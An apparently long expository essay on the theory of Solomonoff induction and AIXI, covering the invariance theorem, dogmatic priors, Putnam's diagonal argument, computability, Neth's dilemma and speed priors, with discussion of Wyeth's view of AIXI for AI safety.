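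We can stretch the same sphere into an ellipsoid, shaped like a rugby ball, while keeping its greatest radius at 1. It too becomes an infinite cylinder in the limit, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36.

| Total length | Surface-to-volume ratio, capsule | Surface-to-volume ratio, ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a sphere) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 2.07 | 2.37 |
| 200 | 2.01 | 2.36 |
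| Value approached | 2 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.36 |
| Infinite cylinder | 2 | 2 |

The difference comes from the taper. For a long thin shape, the ratio is close to twice the average radius along its length divided by the average squared radius. In a cylinder both averages are 1, which gives 2. An ellipsoid narrows towards its ends however long it is, and its averages are π/4 and 2/3, which gives 3π/4. The taper disappears in the infinite case, so someone who studied only the infinite cylinder would get the ratio wrong for every long ellipsoid.

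The infinite system that a limit seems to describe may also not exist. The surface-to-volume ratio of a sphere of radius r is 3/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows, but no infinite sphere has a ratio of zero, because every point in space is a finite distance from the centre. In physics, an infinite system can also behave differently from every finite one. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs. Any finite row obeys the conservation of energy, but an infinite row can start moving with no cause and no source of energy.

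Solomonoff induction resembles the capsule in some respects and the ellipsoid in others. It can be approximated by a series of predictors in which the Nth runs every program of up to N bits for N steps. As N grows, the probability that these predictors give to any string approaches M(x), so the ideal describes the later predictors correctly in this respect. But every predictor in the series finishes its calculation, which the ideal never could. A conclusion that depends on the ideal being uncomputable, such as that no program could reproduce its forecasts, is true of the ideal but false of every predictor in the series. One therefore has to check separately, for each property of the ideal, whether the finite predictors share it.

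Even if the limit is well behaved, the machines we can build may be far from it. Knowing that long capsules have a ratio close to 2 doesn't help much with a sphere, whose ratio is 3. A commenter on the cut-off predictor pointed out that any realistic time limit would exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computing. This problem especially affects arguments about the ideal that rely on very slow programs, such as the argument about manipulative agents.

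Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises the unsettled question of whether Solomonoff induction is an ideal or itself only an approximation. If correct reasoning must allow for uncomputable worlds, for instance, then Solomonoff induction is also a simplification, and approximating it more closely would not always be an improvement.

### Wyeth's defence of AIXI

In his entry for Arbital, Yudkowsky compares AIXI to a perfect rolling sphere, and Norton's distinction makes this comparison easier to judge. A perfect solid sphere of any size or weight rolls down a slope with 5/7 of the acceleration it would have if it slid without friction. A real ball that is nearly round and nearly rigid accelerates at nearly that rate, so the sphere is a good idealisation of the ball's motion. Nobody has shown in general that a very capable AI system departs from AIXI by similarly small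 amounts. Yudkowsky presents the comparison as an aid to picturing the simple case first, and that use does not require such a proof.

Cole Wyeth, a researcher who specialises in AIXI, defends it on grounds closer to current practice. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, he acknowledges that getting from the ideal to an efficient system, or even a finite one, often takes a lot of work. But he argues that all theories simplify, and that the important question is when a particular simplification is useful. He regards AIXI as a limit point for agents with bounded resources, and as a middle ground between two groups of researchers who often talk past each other.

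One group works on agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically what an agent is and what could go wrong with a very capable one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is best known for this work. The other group studies the machine-learning systems that companies train. AIXI combines learning and search, which are also central to modern machine learning, and it is powerful enough to raise the problems that agent foundations researchers care about. Wyeth also notes that some successful machine-learning researchers have taken an interest in the surrounding theory. Shane Legg studied AIXI before co-founding DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever has recommended algorithmic information theory for understanding how neural networks generalise. Their interest is weak evidence that the theory is right, since successful people have many interests, but it shows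 that the theory appeals to people outside agent foundations.

Wyeth's main argument is about how much researchers can see inside an AI system. Some approaches to safety assume that they can read the system's picture of the world as a neat diagram of causes and effects. Others study how a network changes during training, and Wyeth worries that this may be too detailed to show which behaviour to aim for. Work on AIXI assumes an intermediate level of access, with a predictive model that nobody can see into and a planner that uses its predictions to pursue a stated goal. He thinks this assumption has turned out to be fairly accurate. A language model trained only to predict text is close to a black box that outputs probabilities, and developers then train it further with rewards.

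He accepts several criticisms. Training with rewards produces a system that acts, but not a separate planner that researchers could inspect or adjust, so the AIXI picture may overstate their access. He says there are strong objections based on agents being part of their world, though he thinks these may matter less if AI develops gradually. Another objection is that AIXI's goal is built in, so AIXI cannot show how training might instil a different one. He agrees that this is a major obstacle but suspects that AIXI can express something similar. He also warns that his career gives him a reason to judge AIXI favourably.

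Wyeth's most important concession is that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best, which means they become accurate as the system gets more data and computing power, with no guarantee of how soon. Constant factors that make no difference in the long run could be large enough to ruin an attempt to give a system exactly the right values, so he hopes to transfer only guarantees that survive such factors. He says the AIXI perspective leads him to think more about controlling AI systems and keeping them open to correction than about getting their values right at the first attempt.

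This claim is narrower than Yudkowsky's and easier to defend, but it leaves open how large the constant factors are, and theory alone may not be able to answer that. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested using AIXI as a baseline and checking when agents trained with rewards behave like it. Such experiments would start to test AIXI in ordinary conditions, as general relativity was tested but AIXI has not been.

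## How much depends on the choice of programming language

Wyeth hopes to carry over from AIXI only the guarantees that hold regardless of constant factors. The best-known constant factor in the theory comes from the choice of universal machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Every weight in the universal prior depends on this choice. An agent may never recover from a poor one, although a predictor eventually does.

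### The invariance theorem

The main reassurance is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Take two universal machines, U and V, and suppose that an interpreter for V, written for U, takes c bits. Any program for V will then run on U if one puts the interpreter in front of it. The shortest program for a string x on U is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest one on V:

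K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The interpreter is the same for every x, so c doesn't grow with x. An interpreter for U, written for V, gives a similar limit in the other direction. Complexity measured in LISP, for example, differs from complexity measured in Python by at most a fixed number of bits.

Random coin flips produce the c-bit interpreter for V with probability 2^(−c), so U's universal prior gives every sequence at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V's gives it. U's prior therefore dominates V's, and the total log loss of a predictor based on U is at most c bits higher than that of one based on V, however long the sequence gets.

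The theorem does not cover every machine that can imitate all others. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a machine that accepts another machine's program only as a row of ones, whose length is the program read as a number. A 20-bit program could then become a million ones, and no fixed constant bounds the increase in length for all programs.

### How large the constant can be

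Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Chaitin later wrote out complete universal machines in LISP, and his figures are of that order. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, a program for a pair of strings needs at most 56 bits more than the combined length of the programs for each string, and a program for any n-bit string needs at most 2n + 140 bits. Another version of *The Limits of Mathematics* uses a slightly different machine, and the constants 56 and 140 become 140 and 469 respectively.

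How much a few hundred bits matter depends on the amount of data. The robot camera in Arbital's dialogue records 66 million bits in a single frame, and an extra loss of 300 bits would be negligible over that much data. But 300 bits correspond to a factor of about 10⁹⁰ in the prior odds, which outweighs anything one could learn from a few dozen observations. For this reason, *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences.

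The constant can be arbitrarily large if one is free to design the machine. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller considers a string s of a million coin flips. Its probability on an ordinary machine is about 2^(−1,000,000), because almost certainly no short program prints it. He then designs a machine that prints s if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with a 1, this machine drops that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is therefore also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

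The ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one, because the interpreter has to contain s, while the rigged machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one. A predictor based on the rigged machine assigns s an absurdly high probability, but its total loss on any sequence is therefore at most one bit more than that of a predictor based on the ordinary machine.

### Grue and a row of zeros

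In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a riddle about which patterns one should expect to continue. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) states it with two hypotheses. The first is that all emeralds are green, and the second is that emeralds found until 2020 are green and those found afterwards are blue. Every emerald seen by 2009 fitted both hypotheses.

The green hypothesis looks simpler because we have a word for green. Another language might instead have the basic colour words "grue", meaning green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and "bleen", meaning blue until 2020 and green afterwards. In that language, "all emeralds are grue" is short, and the green hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue until 2020 and bleen afterwards". Emeralds have stayed green since 2020, which refutes this version of the grue hypothesis but not versions whose dates are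 still in the future.

The choice of programming language can reverse a forecast. Suppose that "zeros for ever" takes 5 bits to write on machine A and "ten zeros, then ones for ever" takes 15. Machine B has the switch built in, so the first takes 15 bits and the second takes 5. Both hypotheses predict the first ten zeros perfectly, so seeing those zeros doesn't change the odds between them. If these are the only two hypotheses, the probability that the next digit is zero is about 99.9% on machine A and 0.1% on machine B.

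| After ten zeros | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds, "zeros for ever" to "ten zeros, then ones" | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Probability that the next symbol is 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Log loss if the next symbol is 0 | 0.001 bits | 10 bits |
| Probability of yet another 0 after that | 1 | 1 |

B loses ten bits for its mistake and then agrees with A. It might have further switches built in, at the twentieth or the thousandth symbol. But "zeros for ever" has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵ on B, so B can lose at most 15 bits in total on an endless row of zeros, and it can be this confidently wrong only once. Even the universal machine in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), designed so that a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of its length, would eventually learn to predict zeros.

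The theorem therefore limits the effect of the choice of language but doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because it gives no reason to prefer A's forecast to B's before the eleventh symbol arrives. Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that Turing machines provide an "essentially objective" measure of simplicity is fair for long sequences but hard to defend for short ones.

If a computable source generates the data, predictors based on different machines almost certainly converge to its probabilities and so to each other. Sterkenburg notes, however, that for any two such predictors there are some sequences on which they never come to agree. He also cites an argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that computable versions of the predictor may disagree for ever even when the source is computable.

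### How a dogmatic prior traps an agent

Machine B recovered because it saw the eleventh symbol regardless of its forecast. The agent with two levers never got evidence that could correct its forecast, because it never pulled the lever it expected to be bad. Leike and Hutter show in five steps how to construct a universal prior that causes the same failure. They call it a dogmatic prior.

1. Choose any computable policy π, meaning a rule that picks an action for every possible history, such as "always pull the left lever". Choose a small number ε, say 0.01. Let ξ be AIXI's ordinary prior over environments.
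2. Define a new environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 for ever.
3. Mix the two into a new prior, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every computable environment still has some weight in ξ′, so it qualifies as a universal prior.
4. Let the agent follow π for any length of time. Since ν and ξ have made identical predictions, their relative weights are still 1 to ε, and ν keeps about 99 per cent of the total.
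5. Compare the next actions, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible reward for ever. If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, which averages to at most 0.01/1.01, or slightly less than 0.01. If it continues, it expects whatever ξ expects from π.

The agent will therefore follow π as long as π's expected reward under ξ is more than 1 per cent of the maximum. A smaller ε lowers this threshold. The agent could get evidence against ν only by departing from π, which it has no reason to do.

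This agent predicts almost as well with ξ′ as it would with ξ, even though acting on ξ′ can lose it nearly all of its reward. Along the path the agent follows, ξ′ gives every course of events slightly more than half the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is less than one bit higher.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns 1/3 on average, even though random guessing would earn 1/2. This happens only when AIXI values future rewards. If it considers only its next reward, it learns to predict well, because the threat of later punishment cannot deter it.

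They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. The underlying machine uses the first m bits of each program to flip the agent's action at each step where the bit is 1. Averaged over all programs, the actions then have no effect on what the agent expects, so it rates every policy as equally good. This result is more fragile, because the machine unnaturally has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime gets longer while the machine stays the same.

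### Legg-Hutter intelligence and Pareto optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the test. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test based on another machine. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as any agent can on a test based on some machine.

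In one of the paper's examples, an agent's first action in a certain environment determines whether it receives a reward of 1 for ever or 0 for ever. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the prior weight, every agent's intelligence score is either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on that first action.

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2009 Hutter listed his proof that AIXI meets this standard among the important results supporting the claim that AIXI is universally optimal. In 2015 he and Leike proved that every policy meets it. If a rival does better than policy π in some environment, the two must choose differently at some point. Some computable environment rewards π's choice forever and punishes the rival's, so the rival doesn't do at least as well as π in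 every environment.

### Is it wrong to refuse a risk?

Wyeth accepts these theorems but doubts that they reveal a defect. He finds it unsurprising that the choice of machine encodes some prior knowledge, and he thinks an agent that judges an experiment too risky is right not to try it. He argues that people can still correct the agent's misconceptions by giving it a suitable history of actions and results to learn from, instead of letting it explore on its own. He regards the argument that manipulative agents could influence the universal prior as a needlessly complicated example of the same problem.

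Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent with an added drive to explore, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever universal machine is used. To do this, it must take actions even when it predicts that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) shows that any agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment will eventually be incapacitated. The thesis also describes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a human mentor, asks for help less and less often, and learns to outperform the mentor. In simulated grids containing traps, Mentee did better than the agents with the optimality guarantee because they often fell into the traps.

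But Wyeth's reply works best if the prior encodes actual knowledge. A dogmatic prior gives the agent a fear that no evidence supports, and the agent cannot distinguish it from a well-founded one. Demonstrations help against the simplest version, because ν is refuted if the agent sees a history in which someone departed from π and still received a reward. A dogma modelled on grue would survive this, such as the belief that departures are harmless until 2030 and disastrous afterwards. No demonstration before 2030 can count against that belief, and after 2030 the agent will not depart from π to test it. The only protection is a prior that gives such beliefs little weight, which again depends on the choice of machine.

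### The search for a natural machine

Hutter called identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. One proposal is to accept a machine only if some reference machine has a short interpreter for it, and perhaps only if it also has a short interpreter for the reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine.

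By their figures, with ε at 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and a policy like "always pull the left lever" has a very short description. Both interpreters could easily fit within the hundreds of bits that Kolmogorov expected between reasonable machines. A limit on interpreter length would therefore rule out Müller's million-bit string but still allow dogmatic priors based on simple policies.

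Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He noticed that rigged machines are hard to imitate, and imagined a random walk in which each machine reads a random bit and becomes the machine it would imitate after reading that bit. If the walk settled down, the share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that machine, and rigged machines would get little weight. He proved that the walk doesn't settle down, because there are endless chains of machines in which each almost always turns into the next, and the walk can follow such a chain without ever returning.

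The walk settles on some smaller collections of machines, but no collection stands out as the right one. If all the output strings are renamed by some computable rule, the renamed collection works just as well. Renaming matters because describing a box of gas as a string of bits requires choosing, for instance, whether to list positions or velocities first. Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail.

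His argument is convincing for any method that treats all encodings alike. We may still prefer one language because of what we know about the world, for example that gemstones rarely change colour on a set date. Sterkenburg observes that such arguments look like arguments for a particular inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. That fits Wyeth's view that the machine encodes knowledge. Choosing a language on these grounds means giving up the hope that the universal prior could be a neutral starting point for everyone.

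### Priors that come from architecture and data

The trap carries over to bounded agents because it needs neither uncomputability nor an infinite list of hypotheses, and the example with two levers had only two. Leike and Hutter say that their results apply generally to Bayesian agents that learn from rewards, provided that one can reweight the prior freely. They mention a notable exception for agents that look further and further ahead in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent.

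The initial biases of real AI systems come from their architecture and training data, not from a universal machine that someone chose. Sterkenburg argues that every learner that can actually run has restrictive biases of this kind, such as neural networks' apparent preference for simple functions. He advises researchers to work out which situations a bias suits, rather than hope that a theory of universal prediction will justify it.

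The claim that almost any behaviour can result does not carry over to bounded agents. Leike and Hutter choose the policy first and then build a prior to enforce it, whereas developers don't normally design a system's expectations to lock it into a particular behaviour. How often ordinary training produces something similar is an empirical question. Bounded agents are worse off in one respect, though. If the environment is computable, AIXI always gives the true hypothesis some weight, so the right demonstration could correct it, whereas a bounded agent may not have that hypothesis at all.

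Suppose developers train a system on records of human operators who never touched a certain valve. The records contain no evidence about what the valve does, so the system's expectations come from its architecture and from what it learned about other valves. If it wrongly expects harm, it will leave the valve alone and the error will persist. If it wrongly expects no harm, it may discover the mistake by causing an accident. Either way, it may predict the results of its usual actions perfectly, so a tester who checks only those predictions will not find the error.

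## What happens to the guarantees when the predictor must be computable

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable on every universal machine, so any predictor people run is a substitute. Solomonoff induction is attractive because it is guaranteed to eventually learn every computable pattern. No substitute can keep this guarantee, because for every program that makes predictions, there is a computable pattern that the program never learns.

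### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap, who had spent decades trying to turn inductive reasoning into a kind of logic. According to Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), Carnap doubted that a machine could invent scientific theories, but he believed that one could often calculate how strongly given observations support a given prediction. Putnam required such a method to be computable and to eventually pick up any computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both conditions.

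The proof is a recipe for a sequence that defeats whichever computable predictor one starts with.

1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the first bit is a 1.
2. Write down the bit that it gave a probability of one half or less. If both got exactly one half, write 0.
3. Show the predictor that bit, ask about the next one, and do the same again.
4. Continue for ever.

For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and writing down the bit it rates less likely each time. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives its next bit a probability above one half, however much of the sequence it has seen. It therefore loses at least one bit of log loss per symbol, which is no better than guessing at random.

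The sequence that defeats a computable predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession sets the probability that the next symbol is 1 at (ones so far + 1) / (symbols so far + 2).

| Seen so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit that the recipe writes next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

Laplace's rule fails on the simple sequence 010101…, losing about 1,005 bits over the first 1,000 symbols. Adding the hypothesis "repeat 01" fixes this case, but the new rule is also computable, so some other sequence defeats it.

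The argument also proves that M is uncomputable. If a program could compute M's predictions, the recipe would produce a computable sequence on which M lost at least one bit per symbol, so M would give the first t symbols a probability of at most 2^(−t). But dominance guarantees that the probability M gives a computable sequence never falls below some positive constant w, and 2^(−t) eventually does. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the proof in this form.

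### Computable, semi-computable and limit-computable

Some uncomputable numbers are further out of reach than others. Logicians distinguish several levels, and three of them matter here.

- A number is computable if a program can work it out to any accuracy one asks for and then stop. An example is π.
- A number is semi-computable if a program can produce estimates that only ever rise and that approach the number, though nobody may be able to tell how far they still have to go.
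- A number is limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on it but may move up and down on the way.

M(x) is semi-computable, because the total weight of the programs found so far to print x can only rise. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as both totals grow. In the following invented example, the computer searches for programs that print x followed by a 1 or a 0. It estimates the probability of a 1 by dividing the total weight of the programs found that print the 1 by the total weight of both groups.

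| Stage of the search | Weight found for x1 | Weight found for x0 | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/64 | 1/64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4/64 | 9/64 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 20/64 | 9/64 | 0.69 |

If no more programs turn up, 0.69 is the correct value, and the stage 2 estimate was further off than the stage 1 estimate despite taking more computing. Leike and Hutter call this kind of procedure an anytime algorithm. You can stop it at any time and read off an answer, which will be close to the correct one if it has run long enough, but you don't know whether it has.

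Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's argument to show that no method can approximate M's predictions through estimates that only rise. If such a method existed, it would confirm after a finite time whenever M gave a 1 a probability above one half. We could then build a sequence by writing ones until the method gives this confirmation, writing a single 0, and repeating the process forever. The confirmation always comes, because continuing with only ones would be a computable pattern, so M's probability for a 1 would eventually rise above one half. The whole sequence is therefore computable, yet it contains infinitely many zeros to which M gave a probability below one half. Each of these zeros adds more than one bit to M's total loss, which contradicts the fixed limit on that loss.

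Variants of M can be harder to compute. One variant leaves out of the sum the programs that eventually stop printing, which requires knowing which programs will print forever. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, the resulting prior is not even limit-computable. Solomonoff's rescaling avoids this problem.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI's choices, under the usual definition, are not limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. The estimates may never reveal the tie, so the preferred action can keep changing. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. The other reason is the way the usual definition values an infinite future, and Leike and Hutter replace that part of the definition. With both changes the agent becomes limit-computable, which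 they regard as the minimum for an ideal that is meant to guide practical work.

Sterkenburg thinks that even limit-computability is too weak a requirement. Anyone who has to make a prediction must at some point stop computing and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, that program and the estimates together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could decide when to stop, nobody could use the predictor.

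Solomonoff induction itself also has exceptions, though much milder ones. Its predictions converge to those of a computable random source with probability 1, but they may fail to converge on individual sequences. Earlier proofs showed that, for a fair coin, some sequences pass every computable test of randomness and yet keep the predictions from settling at one half. Saarinen's (2025) thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends these results to any computable source that always gives both bits at least some minimum probability.

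Such sequences have a combined probability of zero, and no program can print one, so they matter less than Putnam's, which can be as ordinary as 0101…. Saarinen also suggests judging predictors by "practical optimality", which means doing a wide range of useful tasks not much worse than any rival. Approximations to Solomonoff induction might meet this standard where nobody is trying to fool them, but this is a conjecture, and the thesis doesn't test any approximation on real tasks.

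### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, and the standard reply from defenders is that predictors based on different machines almost certainly converge. Critics also object that nobody can run the predictor, and the standard reply is that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders cannot give both replies, because the approximations don't always converge with one another.

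Two predictors converge only if they assign zero probability to the same events. Any two universal priors meet this condition, by the invariance theorem. Two computable predictors may not, because the probability that a computable predictor assigns to the sequence constructed to defeat it shrinks to zero, while another computable predictor may assign that sequence a substantial probability.

For example, predictor A might put half its weight on "zeros for ever" and half on "fair coin", while predictor B has only "fair coin". After ten zeros in a row, A gives a probability of 99.9 per cent to the zeros never ending. B gives this a probability of zero and still rates the next bit at one half. Their predictions move further apart with each new zero, although both have the same data. In a general theorem that Neth cites, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart show that if one predictor gives zero probability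 to something that another gives a positive probability, the second must give some probability to the two of them drifting towards complete disagreement.

One might accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but all of them would exclude some computable sequences in advance. Neth objects that this exclusion is a substantive assumption about the world, the kind that Solomonoff induction was supposed to make unnecessary.

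The argument shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but not how often it fails. Neth treats the method of approximation as a black box, so the theorem covers predictors as crude as B. Suppose two approximations use the same machine and the same list of programs, but one allows each program a thousand steps per symbol and the other a million. They will eventually agree on any sequence that a program on the list can print within the smaller limit. They could disagree permanently on a computable sequence only if its pattern took more steps to compute than at least one of them allows. This is a real limitation, but a less alarming one than if the choice of language permanently affected every prediction.

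Another possible solution, suggested by a referee of Neth's paper, is that an agent might hold M's probabilities as its actual beliefs and use the approximations only to calculate and report them, much as someone who writes 3.14 still means π. Neth agrees that this would solve the problem if it were possible, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it can presumably represent and act on only a computable one.

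The comparison with π also fails on accuracy. We know that 3.14 is within 0.002 of π, but no program can give such an error bound for approximations to M's predictions in general, because those predictions would then be computable. The agent also has to act on the probabilities it reports. If a program produces them, there is a defeating sequence on which the agent keeps giving the actual next bit a probability of at most one half, whatever its "real" beliefs are. Knowing what an AI system will do therefore requires studying the approximation.

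### Is Solomonoff induction a gold standard?

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that his universal prior could serve as a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data, even though no computer can calculate it. Sterkenburg objects both to describing machine learning as progress towards this standard and to recommending that researchers aim for it.

One objection to describing a system as an approximation of Solomonoff induction is that every computable predictor approximates some version of M, Solomonoff's universal prior. This includes bad predictors, such as one that always expects the last bit to repeat. One can design a universal machine on which every program of up to a million bits runs this predictor and all other predictors need longer programs. If one ignores those longer programs, only the bad predictor remains, but as one raises the limit, the results approach a genuine universal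 prior. Saying that a system approximates Solomonoff induction is therefore meaningless unless one also specifies the machine and the limits.

M's distinctive merit is universal reliability, which means that it eventually predicts well for any computable source of data. No computable approximation has this property, so universal reliability cannot explain why one approximation is better than another. Sterkenburg concludes that the recommendation to approximate M amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, which hardly requires the mathematics.

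One defence comes from ideal epistemology, the study of how a reasoner without human limitations ought to think. Sterkenburg draws the comparison, citing Jennifer Carr's article "Why Ideal Epistemology?" (2021). On this view, a norm can be worth knowing even if nobody can fully satisfy it. For example, no one's beliefs are perfectly consistent, but someone who finds a contradiction in their beliefs knows that something needs fixing. This defence works well for consistency, because it is a single standard and we can recognise particular violations of it. It works less well for M, because each universal machine gives a different standard and we usually cannot tell how far a given prediction is from any of them.

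Hutter's defence is more practical. In their papers, he and Leike present models such as Solomonoff induction as theoretical solutions to learning, which are valuable if ordinary machines can approximate them. They add that AIXI, though only an ideal, has inspired impressive applications. Sterkenburg allows that researchers may have found the ideal inspiring. That leaves open whether their programs worked because they resembled it.

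The finite version of the log-loss bound gives the gold standard better support. The equally weighted average of N computable predictors is computable, and on any sequence its total log loss is at most log₂ N bits more than that of the best predictor. That is about 20 bits for a million predictors and 30 for a billion. Adding hypotheses therefore takes a lot of computing but reduces accuracy very little, so "include as many as you can" is more informative advice than Sterkenburg suggests.

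The bound is compatible with Putnam's argument. On the sequence that defeats the average of a million predictors, the average loses at least 1,000 bits over the first 1,000 symbols, so even the best predictor on the list must have lost at least 980. The average does badly only where every predictor on the list does badly, which is still a problem if the list lacks good predictors.

### Why a closer approximation can predict worse

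Getting closer to an ideal does not always help when the ideal itself is out of reach. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956 with their theory of second best. If the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Suppose an efficient market needs both competition and a charge on pollution, but the charge is politically impossible. A monopoly that keeps its output low to raise prices may then do less harm than several competing firms that produce and pollute more. Breaking up the monopoly would bring the market closer to the ideal in one respect but could leave people worse off.

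Solomonoff induction requires running every program with no time limit. Suppose a computer can run only about a million steps per prediction. It can give about 1,000 steps to each of the roughly 1,000 programs of up to 9 bits, or one step to each of the roughly one million programs of up to 19 bits. The second option includes more of the programs that Solomonoff induction uses, but if the right program has 8 bits and needs 200 steps, the computer will find it only with the first option.

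Running the same programs for longer can also make a prediction worse, as at stage 2 of the invented search. If the next bit is a 1, going from stage 1 to stage 2 increases the loss on that bit by about 1.4 bits. The total loss over the whole string does not increase, because the newly found programs also print x and so raise its weight. A predictor that had included them from the start would have lost about 1.4 bits less on the earlier symbols. More computing never increases this total, which is the quantity the theorems limit, but it can worsen a prediction that someone needs now.

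Better planning makes an agent more like AIXI, but if the agent is wrong about the world, it may just carry out a harmful plan more effectively.

### AIXItl and the speed priors

Hutter's 2000 paper already included a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate. To prevent a program from being selected just for outputting a huge number, AIXItl first discards any program for which it can't find a proof, within a set length, that the program never overestimates its reward.

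AIXItl is guaranteed to do at least as well as any agent with the same limits on program length (l) and computing time per cycle (t), as measured by the rewards that can be proved for each agent. It needs a computing time of about t × 2^l per cycle, plus the time to search for proofs. If l is 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, each cycle takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running a single candidate program, so nobody could use the guarantee in practice.

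Speed priors take a different approach and give slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the first in 2002. It comes from a search that works in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, add a simpler variant, S_Kt, in which a program that takes t steps to print the data has the weight

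2^(−ℓ(p)) / t

A computable predictor can divide each program's weight by its running time, so that doubling the time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit of length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps then has a weight of 2⁻³⁰. Programs that take more than T steps add at most 1/T to the total weight, so a computer can stop each program after T steps with a known margin of error.

The guarantee becomes slightly weaker. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n symbols of a sequence. Its weight after n symbols is 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n², so the total log loss of S_Kt is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. This bound keeps growing with n, but very slowly. For a million symbols it is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for M.

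Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence length n, such as n² or n³. If a predictor that knows the source has an expected loss of L over n symbols, S_Kt's expected loss is at most 2D + 2√(LD) higher, where D grows in proportion to log n.

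They could not extend this result to Schmidhuber's prior, which gives a program p of length ℓ(p) and running time t a weight of roughly 2^(−2ℓ(p))/t. This in effect penalises length twice. Programs that print random data are long because they must contain the random bits, and the double penalty on those bits makes the bound useless. It is not known whether the prior still predicts random sources well.

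| Predictor | Sources for which there is a guarantee | Worst-case computing time for n symbols |
|---|---|---|
| M | All computable sources | No program can compute it |
| S_Kt | Sources that a program can estimate in polynomial time | Doubly exponential, like 2^(2^n) |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Fixed sequences that a program can print in polynomial time | Exponential, like 2^n |
| Vovk's predictor (1989) | Sources within limits on time and complexity that the user sets beforehand | Polynomial |

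Doubly exponential time grows much faster than exponential time. For n = 10, 2^n is about a thousand, while 2^(2^n) has 309 digits. These are worst cases. If a program can print the sequence in polynomial time, computing Schmidhuber's prior also takes only polynomial time, because the search soon reaches that program, but computing S_Kt still takes exponential time.

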